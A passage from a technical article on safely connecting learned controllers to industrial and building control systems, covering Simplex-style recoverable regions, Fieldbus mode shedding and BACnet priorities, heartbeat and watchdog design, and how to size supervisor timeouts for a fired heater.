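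Testing is a poor substitute for such a rule, because a plant that settles at every regular switching rate an engineer tries may still be unstable under some other pattern. For systems with two state variables, stability under every constant and every periodic pattern implies stability under all patterns, but *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that this implication fails in general. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, review results showing that the general question of whether a system is stable under all patterns is computationally intractable or undecidable.

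Paxman and Vinnicombe report that Morse and Hespanha (2002), in *Switching between stabilizing controllers*, proved that engineers can rewrite any family of stabilizing linear controllers so that no switching pattern, however fast, destabilizes the plant. The rewritten controllers contain a model of the process. Paxman and Vinnicombe apply a related construction to the spring example, adding memory to the two plain gains. The same switching pattern is then stable, but the states take more than 50 seconds to settle. Resetting the added memory at each switch makes recovery much faster, even when the plant's state comes from an estimator.

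### The recoverable region

Everything so far assumes that both controllers stabilize the plant. A learned controller may not, so the question is whether the base layer can still recover the plant from the state the learned controller leaves it in. The Simplex architecture addresses this problem with an unproven high-performance controller, a simple trusted one, and a monitor that chooses between them. It was designed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

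The recoverable region is the set of states from which the trusted controller can bring the plant back without breaking a safety limit. The monitor allows the learned controller's next action only if the predicted next state is inside this region, and otherwise switches to the trusted controller immediately. If the plant starts inside the region, it stays there, because either the action leads to another recoverable state or the trusted controller takes over from one. This holds however the learned controller behaves, even if it is wrong, slow or malicious.

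In the heater, the region depends on more than the outlet temperature. Suppose the outlet must stay below 365 °C and the five-minute model has a dead time of one minute. If the learned controller has held the fuel at 90% for the last minute, the outlet is heading for about 444 °C. At 348 °C the outlet is still below its setpoint, so a monitor that checks only the temperature would not detect a problem. But the outlet will pass 365 °C within the next minute even if the base layer cuts off all the fuel.

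The recoverable region also depends on how the idle controller is prepared. Output tracking copies the supervisor's output even when it is wrong, as with the 90% fuel here, so it can shrink the region while making the transfer smoother. A designer who adds output tracking has to include it when calculating the region.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a monitor around a small neural network that balances a real inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. Their trusted controller is a fixed set of gains on the arm's and pole's angles and speeds. They approximate its recoverable region by an ellipsoid,

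xᵀPx < 1

where x holds the four angles and speeds and P is a matrix that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible. The network loses control when the index xᵀPx reaches 1 and regains it only when the index has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs are fresh. When a strong push sent the pole toward falling, the monitor switched and the trusted controller recovered it.

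The guarantee in this experiment is weaker than the one argued for above. Nesti and colleagues checked the current state instead of the predicted one, because their timing was tight and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. One bad action could therefore carry the pole out of the true region before the next check, but this never happened in their tests. They sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, to look for states wrongly marked as recoverable. They found none, but they note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. The slowest trip from the measurement through the network and back took 3.98 milliseconds, and the control period was 4 milliseconds.

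An estimated safe region that is too large is dangerous, and one that is too small causes unnecessary switches away from a sound controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce these unnecessary switches for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Before deployment, they calculate, for each range of path curvature, the states from which a trusted controller provably returns the robot to the path. While the robot is driving, the monitor uses only the regions for the curvature just ahead. It has more than one trusted controller and allows an action if any of them could recover from its result. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average, and the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

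They also explain why they prefer switching over safety filters and blending. A safety filter makes the smallest correction that keeps each action safe, but near a limit the correction can turn on and off rapidly and wear out the actuators. Blending mixes the two controllers' outputs in changing proportions. The mixture can cancel out useful corrections or settle at a point that is neither controller's target, and it is harder to prove safe.

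### What this gives for a neural policy

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex design as the layer that keeps such systems safe in operation, partly because formal proofs about large neural networks scale badly. Simplex requires a proof about the base layer instead of the network. The plant owner therefore needs a model of the plant under its base layer, a measurement or estimate of every state that matters, and enough computing time before each action, but no theory of the policy.

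That is a demanding requirement for a process plant. The pendulum has four state variables and the robot's certificate covers two, while a refinery unit has dozens of interacting loops, along with dead times and valves that reach their limits. Nesti and colleagues used an envelope of safety limits instead of a calculated region for their second machine, a rover that drives down a corridor by laser scanner and camera. They recommend this approach where engineers cannot write equations that cover all the unsafe situations. Most plants will probably have to do the same, with margins wide enough to allow for heat or material already on its way.

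Staying in the recoverable region does not guarantee that the plant runs well. The policy can let the plant drift to the edge, lose control to the fallback, regain it and let the plant drift out again, indefinitely. The dwell-time theorem does not rule out this cycle, because it requires a known settling rate for both controllers, and the policy's is unknown. Jäger and colleagues argue that no minimum wait is necessary once the robot is well inside the region, but their proof covers the trusted controller and does not show that the learned one settles.

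In practice, engineers still tune the switch by trial. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a laboratory cart that swings a pole upright with one learned policy and balances it with another. The switch worked satisfactorily after its designers widened the limits for staying in balancing mode, which lengthened the effective dwell time without a timer. Of the controllers they trained in simulation, only one worked on the real cart. With one of the others, the pole swung for 200 seconds without reaching the region where the balancing policy could take over.

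## How does a control system take a setpoint back from a supervisory computer?

A control system takes a setpoint back from a supervisory computer by changing the mode of the loop that receives it. On the heater, that loop is the flow controller, which can take its setpoint from the learned controller, the temperature controller or an operator. Manufacturers' manuals for Foundation Fieldbus, a standard for digital networks that link a plant's instruments, valves and controllers, describe the procedure in detail.

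Control software on these networks consists of function blocks. An input block reads a sensor, a PID block (a PI controller with an optional derivative term) calculates an output, and an output block moves a valve. According to National Instruments' *FieldPoint FP-3000 User Manual*, the standard defines each block's parameters but not its equations. Different manufacturers therefore use the same parameter names, many of which also appear in DeltaV, Emerson's DCS.

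### Modes

National Instruments' *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* defines the four mode fields that every block has. The target is the requested mode. The actual mode is the one the block is in, and nobody can write to it directly. The permitted field lists the modes that may become targets. The normal field records the usual mode for reference and does not affect the block.

The main modes form a ladder:

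- Remote output (ROut): a supervisory computer writes the block's output, and the block's own calculation has no effect.
- Remote cascade (RCas): a supervisory computer writes the setpoint.
- Cascade (Cas): another block supplies the setpoint.
- Automatic (Auto): an operator enters the setpoint.
- Manual (Man): an operator enters the output.

The manuals give manual mode priority over automatic, and automatic priority over cascade. A shed therefore moves a block to a higher-priority mode, although an operator would probably call this a step down.

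Three other modes are not on the ladder. Out of service stops the block. In local override, an interlock or a tracking signal sets the output. In initialization manual (IMan), the block has nowhere to send its output, usually because the block below it is taking its setpoint from elsewhere. Local override and IMan cannot be targets, but a block enters them when conditions require it, which is one reason the actual mode can differ from the target.

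A target can also include two modes. In one example in the FP-3000 manual, the engineer selects both Cas and Auto for an output block, so that the block runs in cascade if possible and otherwise falls back to automatic.

### The handshake

Suppose the temperature controller is in charge, the fuel setpoint is 55%, and an operator wants to connect the learned controller. Fieldbus manuals call the supervisory computer the host.

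1. The operator changes the flow controller's target to RCas. Its actual mode is still Cas.
2. The flow controller publishes its current setpoint, 55%, as RCAS_OUT. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000) defines this value as the setpoint after ramping, filtering and limiting, so the host receives the value that the loop is really following.
3. The host reads RCAS_OUT and starts its own calculation from 55%.
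4. The host writes 55% to RCAS_IN with the status "good cascade".
5. The flow controller's actual mode changes to RCas, and its setpoint follows RCAS_IN. The valve's output block stays in Cas below it, which Yokogawa's *YVP20S User Manual* gives as the normal arrangement.

The third step depends entirely on the host's software. An MPC program can treat the 55% as its last move and calculate changes from it. A neural policy that outputs a complete setpoint instead of a change has no stored value to initialize, so it may write 55% once and 62% a minute later.

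The flow controller may not soften that step. National Instruments describes the setpoint's rate limits as acting in Auto mode. The setpoint's high and low limits apply to a remote setpoint only if the engineer selects an option for it, which Rosemount's PID block does not support. According to its manual, unsupported options look the same on the configuration screen as supported ones, so an engineer could select this option and get no protection.

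A learned controller can instead limit its own steps. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes one for hotel cooling valves that can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, measured from the last command the valve received, whoever issued it. If the existing loop had left the valve at 35% and the policy wanted 80%, the first command would be 45%, and the fifth would reach 80%. So far the policy has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, with its commands logged but not sent.

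The temperature controller also needs a handshake, because its output is no longer used by the flow controller. The flow controller publishes its setpoint as BKCAL_OUT, which the temperature controller reads as BKCAL_IN. The temperature controller's actual mode changes to IMan, a form of output tracking in which its output copies BKCAL_IN directly instead of approaching it gradually. When the flow controller returns to Cas, the temperature controller leaves IMan without a command and starts from the value it was copying.

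The FP-3000 manual shows the sequence on a small heated enclosure. The engineer sets the PID block's target mode to Auto, but its actual mode is IMan because the output block below it is not yet in Cas. Once the engineer puts the output block in Cas, the PID block goes to Auto.

Two options change what the temperature controller starts from. One makes BKCAL_OUT carry the measured flow instead of the setpoint. With that option, if the meter reads 53% while the setpoint is 55%, the temperature controller starts 2 points too low. The other turns on setpoint tracking while the temperature controller is in IMan.

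### When the host stops writing

In RCas, the host has to keep refreshing RCAS_IN. If it does not do so within the SHED_RCAS time, the status of RCAS_IN changes to bad and the block sheds, according to Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*. Because the bad status triggers the shed, a host that is still running can also make the block shed by writing a bad status. Remote output works the same way, with ROUT_IN and its own timeout.

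SHED_RCAS belongs to the resource block, which holds the settings for a whole device. Every function block in the device uses the same value, as Honeywell notes in a manual for its SLG 700 instruments. If a host writes to one loop every ten seconds and to another every five minutes, the timeout has to be longer than five minutes for both.

DeltaV's equivalent is SHED_TIME. A contributor to *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a thread on a DeltaV users' forum, writes that a block sheds if the host's value has not *changed* within that time, whereas the fieldbus manuals require only a fresh write. If the contributor is right, a working learned controller that keeps writing 55% throughout a quiet hour would lose control of the loop. Repeatedly writing the same value to a spare loop for a few minutes would show which rule a particular system follows.

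A setting called SHED_OPT determines where the block goes. It has four destinations, each available with "normal return" or "no return". With normal return, only the actual mode changes. The target stays RCas, so the block goes back to the host once good writes resume. With no return, the target changes too, so the shed is latched and somebody has to request RCas again.

| SHED_OPT setting | Flow controller's mode after the shed | What then controls the heater | Target after "no return" |
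|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shed | Cas if permitted, otherwise Auto, otherwise Man | The temperature controller, if Cas is permitted | The mode after the shed |
| Shed to Auto | Auto | The flow controller alone, at the last fuel setpoint | Auto |
| Shed to Manual | Man | No controller; the valve stays at its last position | Man |
| Shed to retained target | Cas if the target field also names Cas, otherwise Auto | The temperature controller, if the target names Cas | Cas |

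The last cell is odd because Yokogawa gives Cas as the new target even when the block has gone to Auto. National Instruments describes every no-return option as changing the target to the mode the block is in after the shed. An engineer who relies on this setting should test it on the device.

Normal shed also depends on the flow controller's permitted modes. If somebody has removed Cas from them, perhaps to keep operators from selecting it by mistake, the flow controller sheds to Auto and the temperature controller stays disconnected.

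### Two settings on the heater

The learned controller writes 55% at 12:00 and then crashes. The outlet is at 350 °C, and SHED_RCAS is set to three minutes. At 12:10 the feed rate falls by 10%.

With *normal shed, normal return*, the flow controller leaves RCas at 12:03. It may pass briefly through Auto, holding 55%, while the cascade initializes. GE Energy's *FVP 110 Fieldbus Valve Positioner Manual* gives this sequence, RCas to Auto to Cas, for a valve block. The temperature controller has been copying 55% in IMan, so it then takes over without a bump. When the feed falls, the outlet warms by about 2 °C in the five-minute model used earlier, and the temperature controller cuts the fuel to about 49.5%. At 12:30 the learned controller restarts, reads 49.5% from RCAS_OUT and writes it to RCAS_IN. The flow controller then returns to RCas without an operator's request.

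With *shed to Auto, no return*, the flow controller also leaves RCas at 12:03 but keeps holding 55%. The temperature controller stays in IMan. When the feed falls, nothing reduces the fuel, and the outlet passes 365 °C at about 12:21 on its way to the 367 °C calculated earlier. The flow controller's display looks fine throughout, because the controller is in automatic and the fuel is at its setpoint. Its target and actual modes agree, so a screen that highlights differences between them doesn't flag this controller. If an engineer has stored RCas in the normal field, a screen can compare that field with the actual mode and show that the loop has shed.

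An operator might notice the overheating when the outlet reaches 365 °C and put the flow controller in Cas. The temperature controller then starts from an output of 55%, and because the outlet is 15 °C too hot, its integral action removes fuel at about 6 points a minute. But if setpoint tracking was on during IMan, the temperature controller's setpoint has followed the outlet up to 365 °C, and the controller holds the outlet there.

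Shed to Auto would have been reasonable if the learned controller had been writing the temperature controller's setpoint, because the outlet temperature would have stayed under control at its last target.

Normal return can cause rapid switching, because it reconnects the host each time a failing network link recovers and SHED_OPT has no dwell time to prevent this. The no-return option avoids the problem, but the plant may then run without its supervisor until somebody has time to reconnect it. *How to Fully Benefit from Function Blocks of Foundation Fieldbus*, which tested different block options on a level-to-flow cascade, observes that high safety often conflicts with high availability. For this heater, normal shed with no return looks like the best of the eight settings, because the temperature controller takes over automatically and the learned controller stays out until an operator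 reconnects it.

Some of a supervisor's commands may have no shed timer. Fieldbus has a version of RCAS_IN for on-off values, with the same timeout. But according to the forum thread, DeltaV's block for on-off devices such as open/closed valves has no RCas mode, and mode shedding works only in the remote modes. If a learned controller opens a valve through such a block and then crashes, the valve stays open unless an engineer has written separate logic to close it.

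### Rockwell's separate choices

The PPID instruction, a PID block for Rockwell's programmable controllers, splits the decision into parts. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* lists four triggers: a failed output, a failed measurement, a failed setpoint and an interlock that is not OK. "Shed" is a broader term there, since only the failed setpoint corresponds to losing a supervisor. For that trigger the engineer makes four choices:

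- the output: take no action, hold the last value or use a preset one;
- the setpoint: hold the last value, use a preset one or use the last measurement;
- the loop mode: take no action, go to manual or go to a setting labelled "Auto/Manual";
- whether all of this latches until a reset.

That makes 54 combinations, compared with eight for SHED_OPT. The preset setpoint is an improvement because a fieldbus loop that sheds to Auto normally keeps the host's last setpoint, even if it was poor. Using the last measurement as the setpoint has the same effect as setpoint tracking. The engineer can also choose whether to latch the shed separately for each trigger, for example after an interlock but not after a lost setpoint.

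The mode choices don't include cascade, however, so a heater built on this instruction would need extra logic to reconnect its temperature controller. These settings also don't include a timeout, so other logic has to mark the setpoint as failed when the host stops writing.

### BACnet's priority array

Many learned controllers run in buildings, where the common protocol, BACnet, resolves competing commands by priority rather than by mode. ASHRAE (2025), the engineering society behind the standard, quotes the rule in an official interpretation. Each commandable value, such as a setpoint, has an array of 16 slots, and slot 1 has the highest priority. A program or a person writes a value to one slot, and the object uses the value in the highest-priority slot that is not empty. To withdraw (relinquish) a command, the writer puts a Null in the same slot. If all 16 slots are empty, the object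 uses a stored value named Relinquish_Default, as the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains.

Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* lists the company's conventions for the slots. Slots 1 and 2 are for life safety, 5 is for critical equipment, 8 for an operator's override, 15 for schedules and 16 for anything else. Slots 9 to 14 are free for other uses. An air handler's supply temperature setpoint might look like this:

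| Slot | Writer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Operator | empty |
| 13 | Learned controller | 18 °C |
| 15 | Schedule | 16 °C |
| Relinquish default | Installer | 14 °C |

The setpoint is 18 °C. If the learned controller writes a Null to slot 13, the setpoint becomes 16 °C immediately, with no change of mode. If the operator writes 13 °C to slot 8, that value applies, and the learned controller's later writes go into slot 13 but don't change the setpoint. The learned controller therefore has to read the setpoint back to find out whether it is in control.

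VOLTTRON's *BACnet Driver*, part of an open-source platform for building-control software, writes to slot 16 unless the engineer specifies another, so in this example the schedule in slot 15 would always override its commands. A forgotten command can instead stay in force too long. Schneider Electric describes a case in which an operator switched a point off by hand, and it stayed off although the building's program was commanding it on. The operator's command had a higher priority than the program's and remained in force until somebody relinquished it or sent another of the same or higher priority.

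The array keeps the schedule's 16 °C while the learned controller is in charge, so the fallback still has its old target, which it would lose with setpoint tracking. But the array has no equivalent of RCAS_OUT or BKCAL_OUT. When the learned controller relinquishes control, the setpoint jumps by 2 °C, and the building controller's own program has to do any smoothing.

The larger difference from Fieldbus is that the priority array has no timer. If the learned controller crashes, it cannot write the Null that would release slot 13, so 18 °C stays there indefinitely. A working controller can relinquish control deliberately. For example, the commercial building controller in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) hands control back to the existing sequence when none of its possible actions is safe.

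Vendors and engineers have to add the timer themselves. One Johnson Controls equipment controller has one for a single value, the occupancy command. If the building system has not written that command within 15 minutes (the default), the equipment returns to its occupied setting, according to Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024). VOLTTRON's *Actuator Agent* can write alternating ones and zeros to a chosen point in each device, every 60 seconds by default. According to its documentation, a device that detects the end of this heartbeat should "ideally" override VOLTTRON's commands and resume normal operation. The device needs logic to watch the heartbeat and clear the slot. Without it, the last command stays in force until a person or another program removes it.

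## How does the control system know that the supervisory controller has stopped?

A heartbeat is a value that one computer changes at regular intervals to show another that it is still running. The simplest kind alternates between one and zero, as VOLTTRON's does. A watchdog timer on the receiving side restarts whenever the value changes, and if the timer runs out, the base layer sheds the supervisor. In Fieldbus, the setpoint also serves as the heartbeat, because each write to a loop's remote setpoint restarts the SHED_RCAS timer.

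### Four kinds of heartbeat

Suppose the learned controller flips a single bit every 60 seconds, and the DCS sheds it if the bit stays the same for 180 seconds. This works if the DCS reads the bit often. But if a gateway between the two computers refreshes its copy only every 120 seconds, the bit flips twice between refreshes, so the DCS always reads the same value and sheds a learned controller that is working. Because two flips look the same as none, the DCS also can't count missed beats from a toggling bit.

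A counter that rises by one each cycle solves both problems. If 44 arrives after 41, the network has lost two beats. A repeated or misordered number is also immediately detectable. A counter does not reveal delay, though. If a message queue holds back five minutes of messages during network trouble and then releases them at the normal pace, the numbers arrive in order but every setpoint is five minutes old.

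A timestamp gives a setpoint's age directly if the two clocks agree. If the learned controller's clock runs three minutes fast, a setpoint that is four minutes old appears to be one minute old. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric* (Gu, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a production-line system that stamps each reading at or near its source, keeps a synchronized clock for the line, and must never act on data more than about two seconds old.

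In a two-way echo, the base layer publishes a number, the supervisor sends it back, and the base layer times the round trip on its own clock, so the two clocks don't have to be compared. SEW-Eurodrive's *Controlling the handshake bit* describes a one-bit version, in which the higher-level controller inverts its bit each time the lower-level controller returns a matching one, and raises a fault if the match takes too long. This logic runs in the higher-level controller, so it detects a failure of the lower-level one. To detect a failed supervisor, an engineer has to reverse the roles and put the timer in the base layer.

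The OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures*, part of a specification for sending safety-related values between machines, lists the errors that each check catches. A sequence number catches lost, repeated, inserted and misordered messages, a checksum catches corrupted data, and an identifier catches messages from the wrong address. Only a timeout with a returned receipt catches unacceptable delay. The specification requires all four checks, and a receiver that finds too many errors replaces the incoming values with fail-safe ones. A supervisor's setpoints are not usually safety messages, but the same errors can affect them.

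### Where the timer runs

A timer on the supervisor's own computer can restart software, but it stops when that computer loses power, so it can't restore control of the heater if the whole machine is down. Elipse's *Define a Watchdog Time-out* describes such a timer in a supervisory package. It ends the communications process if a call to that process lasts more than a minute, which will probably cause a new process to start.

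*Doberman* (2026), a control system for laboratory experiments, therefore runs its watchdog on a remote machine, which can be in another building. The system's coordinating program regularly updates a file on that machine, and a program there raises an alarm if the updates stop. An alarm is enough when somebody is available to act on it. For the heater, the timer should run in the DCS controller that executes the flow loop, because that controller can also change the loop's mode. If that controller also fails, the heater loses base-layer control, which a longer timeout would not prevent.

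A supervisor may be able to interfere even with a timer in the right place. According to a manual on ManualsOnline for a controller called System 32, the host computer can switch off the watchdog by writing −1 to its timeout. A software fault could do the same, so the base layer should reject the supervisor's writes to the timeout.

The action a watchdog takes when it expires also matters. When System 32's timer expires, it puts every output in manual at zero. Rockwell Automation's *COM_IO_WDOG* describes an instruction that resets all of a controller's outputs if an expected write doesn't arrive in time. On the heater, a zero output would normally close the fuel valve and put out the fire, so the heater would trip instead of falling back to base-layer control.

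Manuals also use "watchdog" for a timer that has no connection with the supervisor's heartbeat. The one described in AutomationDirect's *Watch Dog Timer* stops a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs many base layers, if the PLC takes more than 200 milliseconds to finish one pass through its program.

### A heartbeat from the wrong program

A supervisory controller is usually several programs. In the hotel system that Ali and colleagues describe, one service keeps the five-minute clock, calls the learned policy in each cycle, and is the only one that communicates with the building system. The policy runs as a separate service, so if the clock service produced a heartbeat on its own schedule, the heartbeat would continue after the policy had hung. In the production-line system of Gu and colleagues, the controllers publish their setpoints to a shared message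 log, and a bridge program copies them to the PLC. The same problem would arise if the bridge produced the heartbeat.

Communications software can also hide a stopped controller, because it often stores the last setpoint it received and keeps sending it. Each repeat counts as a fresh write, so a timer that checks only for writes never runs out. The forum thread *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)* describes a DeltaV rule that would catch the frozen value, but the rule would also trip when a healthy controller holds its setpoint steady.

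The heartbeat should therefore come from the last step of the control calculation, and it should also depend on the first. One design that meets both conditions uses an echo:

1. The DCS publishes a counter beside its measurements and adds one to it every second.
2. The learned controller reads the counter and the measurements in a single request.
3. It calculates a setpoint and checks it against its limits.
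4. It writes the setpoint and the counter value from step 2 in a single message.
5. The DCS subtracts the returned value from its current count. The result is the age, in seconds, of the measurements behind the setpoint.

If the calculation takes 5 seconds, the age climbs from 5 seconds just after a write to 65 seconds just before the next. The age keeps climbing if the computer crashes, the policy hangs, a gateway serves cached values or a queue is slow, and the DCS sheds when the age passes a limit. The age also keeps climbing if the program that reads measurements stops while the policy keeps calculating from old ones, a fault that an ordinary counter in step 4 would not detect.

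The design depends on fetching the counter and the measurements in a single request, as in step 2. If separate programs fetch them, the counter can be new while the measurements are an hour old. The design also does not detect a bad setpoint calculated promptly from good data.

Engineers can test the arrangement by causing each failure separately: switching off the computer, suspending only the policy, freezing its inputs and unplugging the network cable. Unplugging the cable alone would not reveal that the wrong program is sending the heartbeat.

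### How long the heater can wait

The timeout has an upper limit that comes from the process. Suppose the learned controller writes the fuel setpoint and crashes, and the feed rate falls by 10% at that moment. With fuel held at 55%, the outlet heads for about 367 °C with a time constant of 300 seconds:

T(t) = 350 + 16.7·(1 − e^(−t/300))

If the outlet must stay below 360 °C, the time available is 300 × ln 2.5, or about 275 seconds. A timer that sheds on the third missed write uses 180 of those seconds, and the outlet reaches 357.5 °C in that time.

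The temperature controller needs some of the remaining 95 seconds to work. If a change in fuel takes a minute to reach the outlet, the temperature keeps climbing for that minute whatever the controller does. With the gain of 2% per degree and the integral time of 300 seconds used earlier, and a smooth start from 55%, the outlet peaks at 359.4 °C. The latest safe moment for the shed is about 205 seconds after the crash, not 275.

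A timeout of exactly 180 seconds sheds a healthy controller whose third write arrives a second late, so the practical setting is slightly longer. If the timer measures the age of the data, the setting also has to allow for calculation time. A limit of 190 seconds allows 5 seconds for lateness and 5 seconds for calculation, and the peak is then 359.7 °C.

A timeout calculated this way applies to one loop and one disturbance. If the feed could fall by 20%, the outlet temperature would rise toward 387.5 °C and pass 360 °C in about 93 seconds. Even a timeout of two 60-second write intervals would then be too long. The learned controller would have to write more often, or the base layer would have to correct the outlet temperature itself.

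### How often the timer sheds a sound controller

A shorter timeout protects the heater better but sheds more often over lost messages. With a write every minute there are 1,440 a day. If the network loses each one with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of runs of n misses is roughly

1,440 · pⁿ per day

With p = 1%, the timer on one loop sheds about 14 times a day if it acts on one miss, about once a week if it waits for two, and about once in two years if it waits for three. Ten loops with independent losses, each waiting for three misses, would together shed about once every ten weeks.

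Receivers commonly treat a sender as unresponsive after three missed heartbeats, as in *Constellation*, a control framework for laboratory instruments (Spannagel, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026). Each Constellation heartbeat also includes the sender's state and the time when the next heartbeat is due, so the receiver can adjust its timeout for slow and fast senders. A fieldbus device can't do this because all its loops share one timeout.

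The two-year figure is far too optimistic for a real network, because losses come in bursts. Rebooting a switch can stop every message for several minutes. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) reports on seven years of climate control at more than 30 indoor farms, where network, internet-provider and cloud failures were frequent and some sites lost their connection for hours or days. One cause can also affect many loops at once. In *kepserverex question*, a post on a DeltaV users' forum, an operator of a Tennessee plant describes how a thunderstorm cut the link between a communications server and the DCS, and asks how to add a watchdog alarm.

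In a simple model of bursts, the overall loss stays at 1%, but each lost write has a 50% chance of being followed by another. A timer set for three misses then sheds almost twice a day.

| Misses before the shed | Timeout | Highest outlet temperature after a 10% feed drop | Sheds with independent losses | Sheds with losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 s | 356.1 °C | 14 a day | 7 a day |
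| 2 | 120 s | 357.9 °C | 1 a week | 4 a day |
| 3 | 180 s | 359.4 °C | 1 in 2 years | 2 a day |
| 4 | 240 s | 360.7 °C | 1 in 190 years | 1 a day |

Requiring one more miss before a shed makes sheds 100 times rarer if losses are independent, but only halves their number if losses come in bursts. Waiting for a fourth miss also takes the outlet over its limit. In the extreme case, the same 1% loss is a single outage of about 100 minutes a week, and any timeout shorter than that gives one shed a week.

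Some of these sheds are necessary. During a 100-minute outage the learned controller may be working properly, but its setpoints can't reach the plant, so the heater has to return to its temperature controller. The sheds worth avoiding are those caused by gaps of two or three minutes, and the average loss rate doesn't show how many of these there will be. An engineer can find out by running the heartbeat for several weeks before connecting the learned controller and counting the gaps longer than each candidate timeout.

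### What supplier manuals give as defaults

The default timeouts have little to do with this arithmetic. A manual from the instrument maker PR electronics, reproduced in ManualsLib's *1.13 Resource Block Parameter List, Fieldbus Foundation*, gives a default SHED_RCAS of 640,000 in units of 1/32 of a millisecond, or 20 seconds. With this setting, the heater's flow loop would shed 20 seconds after every write. With the normal-return option, it could go back to the learned controller at the next write and shed again 20 seconds later, changing controllers twice a minute.

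According to ManualsLib's *FOUNDATION™ fieldbus parameters*, from a manual for a valve positioner, the standard library that describes these parameters to configuration software wrongly gives their unit as milliseconds. An engineer who enters 180,000 to set a three-minute timeout therefore gets 5.6 seconds, and would misread the default as nearly 11 minutes.

ManualsOnline's *PID Function Block* correctly recommends increasing the timer if a loop keeps shedding because the timer is set too low. Setting it to zero, however, stops the loop from shedding at all, according to the PR electronics manual *1.0 The Resource Block, Fieldbus Foundation* on ManualsLib. Another supplier's manual, on ManualsOnline, lists the same 640,000 default as read-only, so something has to write to such a device at least every 20 seconds. A small program that repeats the last setpoint every 10 seconds would meet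 that limit, but it would keep doing so after the learned controller had crashed, and the loop would not shed.

The shed time on Honeywell's UDC2500 controller is set in thirds of a second, from 0 to 255, so the longest timeout is 85 seconds (Honeywell, 2007). Zero again means no shed. With a supervisor that writes every minute, this controller sheds after a single missed write, or about 14 times a day if 1% of writes are lost. System 32 allows a timeout of 1 to 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). That range would be enough for the heater, but the maximum would be far too long.

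For comparison, Rockwell Automation's *Configuring the Controller* gives a default of 2.5 seconds before a safety controller's outputs go to their safe states. A safety system can use such a short limit because it does not wait for a supervisor's messages.

### When the controller runs in the cloud

Hosting the learned controller in a remote data centre delays each write slightly, which hardly matters when the writes are a minute apart. Outages matter more, because an internet connection that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. A timer that returns control to the base layer after three missed writes would never trip if that downtime came in two-minute interruptions, but would trip about 105 times a year if it came in five-minute interruptions.

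*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, recommends that a remote optimizer send a planned trajectory instead of one move at a time, so that a local controller can refine it, and that the local side switch to a verified fallback when the deadline is missed or uncertain. With ten minutes of stored fuel setpoints, the heater could keep running through most short interruptions, but the stored setpoints don't account for changes after the cloud calculates them. Here the cloud calculated the plan before the feed fell, so following it leaves the fuel near 55%, and the outlet still passes 360 °C after 275 seconds.

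Many designers keep the fast loop on site. Gu and colleagues run it on a computer in the plant. Their figure of one to two seconds for the whole round trip is a design target, not a measurement. The controllers send a heartbeat every one or two seconds, and the PLC takes over if the heartbeat stops. The cloud only receives a copy of the data, so an internet failure delays that copy but doesn't affect control. At the indoor farms in *IOGRUCloud*, all the control logic also ran locally, and the sites that lost their connection for days carried on normally.

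If the optimizer must stay in the cloud, an on-site gateway usually receives its setpoints and writes them to the DCS. The echo must then travel all the way between the optimizer and the DCS, with the gateway passing the counter through unchanged. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *IEC 61784-3:2021*, the international standard on safety communication, calls this the black channel principle, meaning that the checks run end to end and do not rely on the network in between.

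The other remedy is to have the cloud set the outlet temperature and leave the fuel to the base layer's temperature controller. A 10% drop in feed then warms the outlet by only about 4 °C, even with the one-minute delay before a fuel change takes effect, and whether or not the cloud is still connected. The timeout can therefore be an hour, provided the plant can safely hold the temperature setpoint for that long.

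## Which bad data should end supervisory control while the link still works?

A setpoint can arrive on time, with a current counter value, and still be wrong. The learned controller may have used a reading from a broken thermometer, or made a bad calculation from good measurements. Input checks test each measurement before the learned controller uses it, and they identify the instrument that needs repair. Request checks test the resulting setpoint and catch a bad value whatever its cause, but they don't identify the cause. Request checks belong in the DCS, where a fault in the supervisor can't disable them.

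### Four checks on a measurement

A range check rejects a reading outside fixed limits, such as a heater outlet temperature below 0 °C or above 450 °C. It catches broken wires and failed transmitters, which usually send a value at one end of the scale, and it catches some unit mix-ups. It misses wrong values that fall within the limits. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added artificial disturbances to recordings from a real sodium test loop. A simple limit alarm raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate was only 11% even for the most severe disturbances.

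A rate-of-change check rejects a reading that has moved too far since the last one. The limit can be based on how fast the process can change. In the five-minute heater model, cutting off all the fuel cools the outlet by about 27 °C in the first minute, so a faster fall must come from the instrument. But a limit that wide accepts a sudden error of 10 °C, and a tighter one may reject true readings during a real upset. The check also misses any error that stays constant after it appears. Blakely's detector, which was built on rates of change, did no better than chance against a constant offset. It did slightly worse than chance against a frozen sensor, because a frozen signal changes less than a healthy one.

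The check also needs a way to recover. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulates ventilation control with a rule that rejects a carbon dioxide reading more than 800 parts per million from the previous valid one. If the concentration really does jump by more than the limit, such a rule can keep rejecting good readings indefinitely unless it expires.

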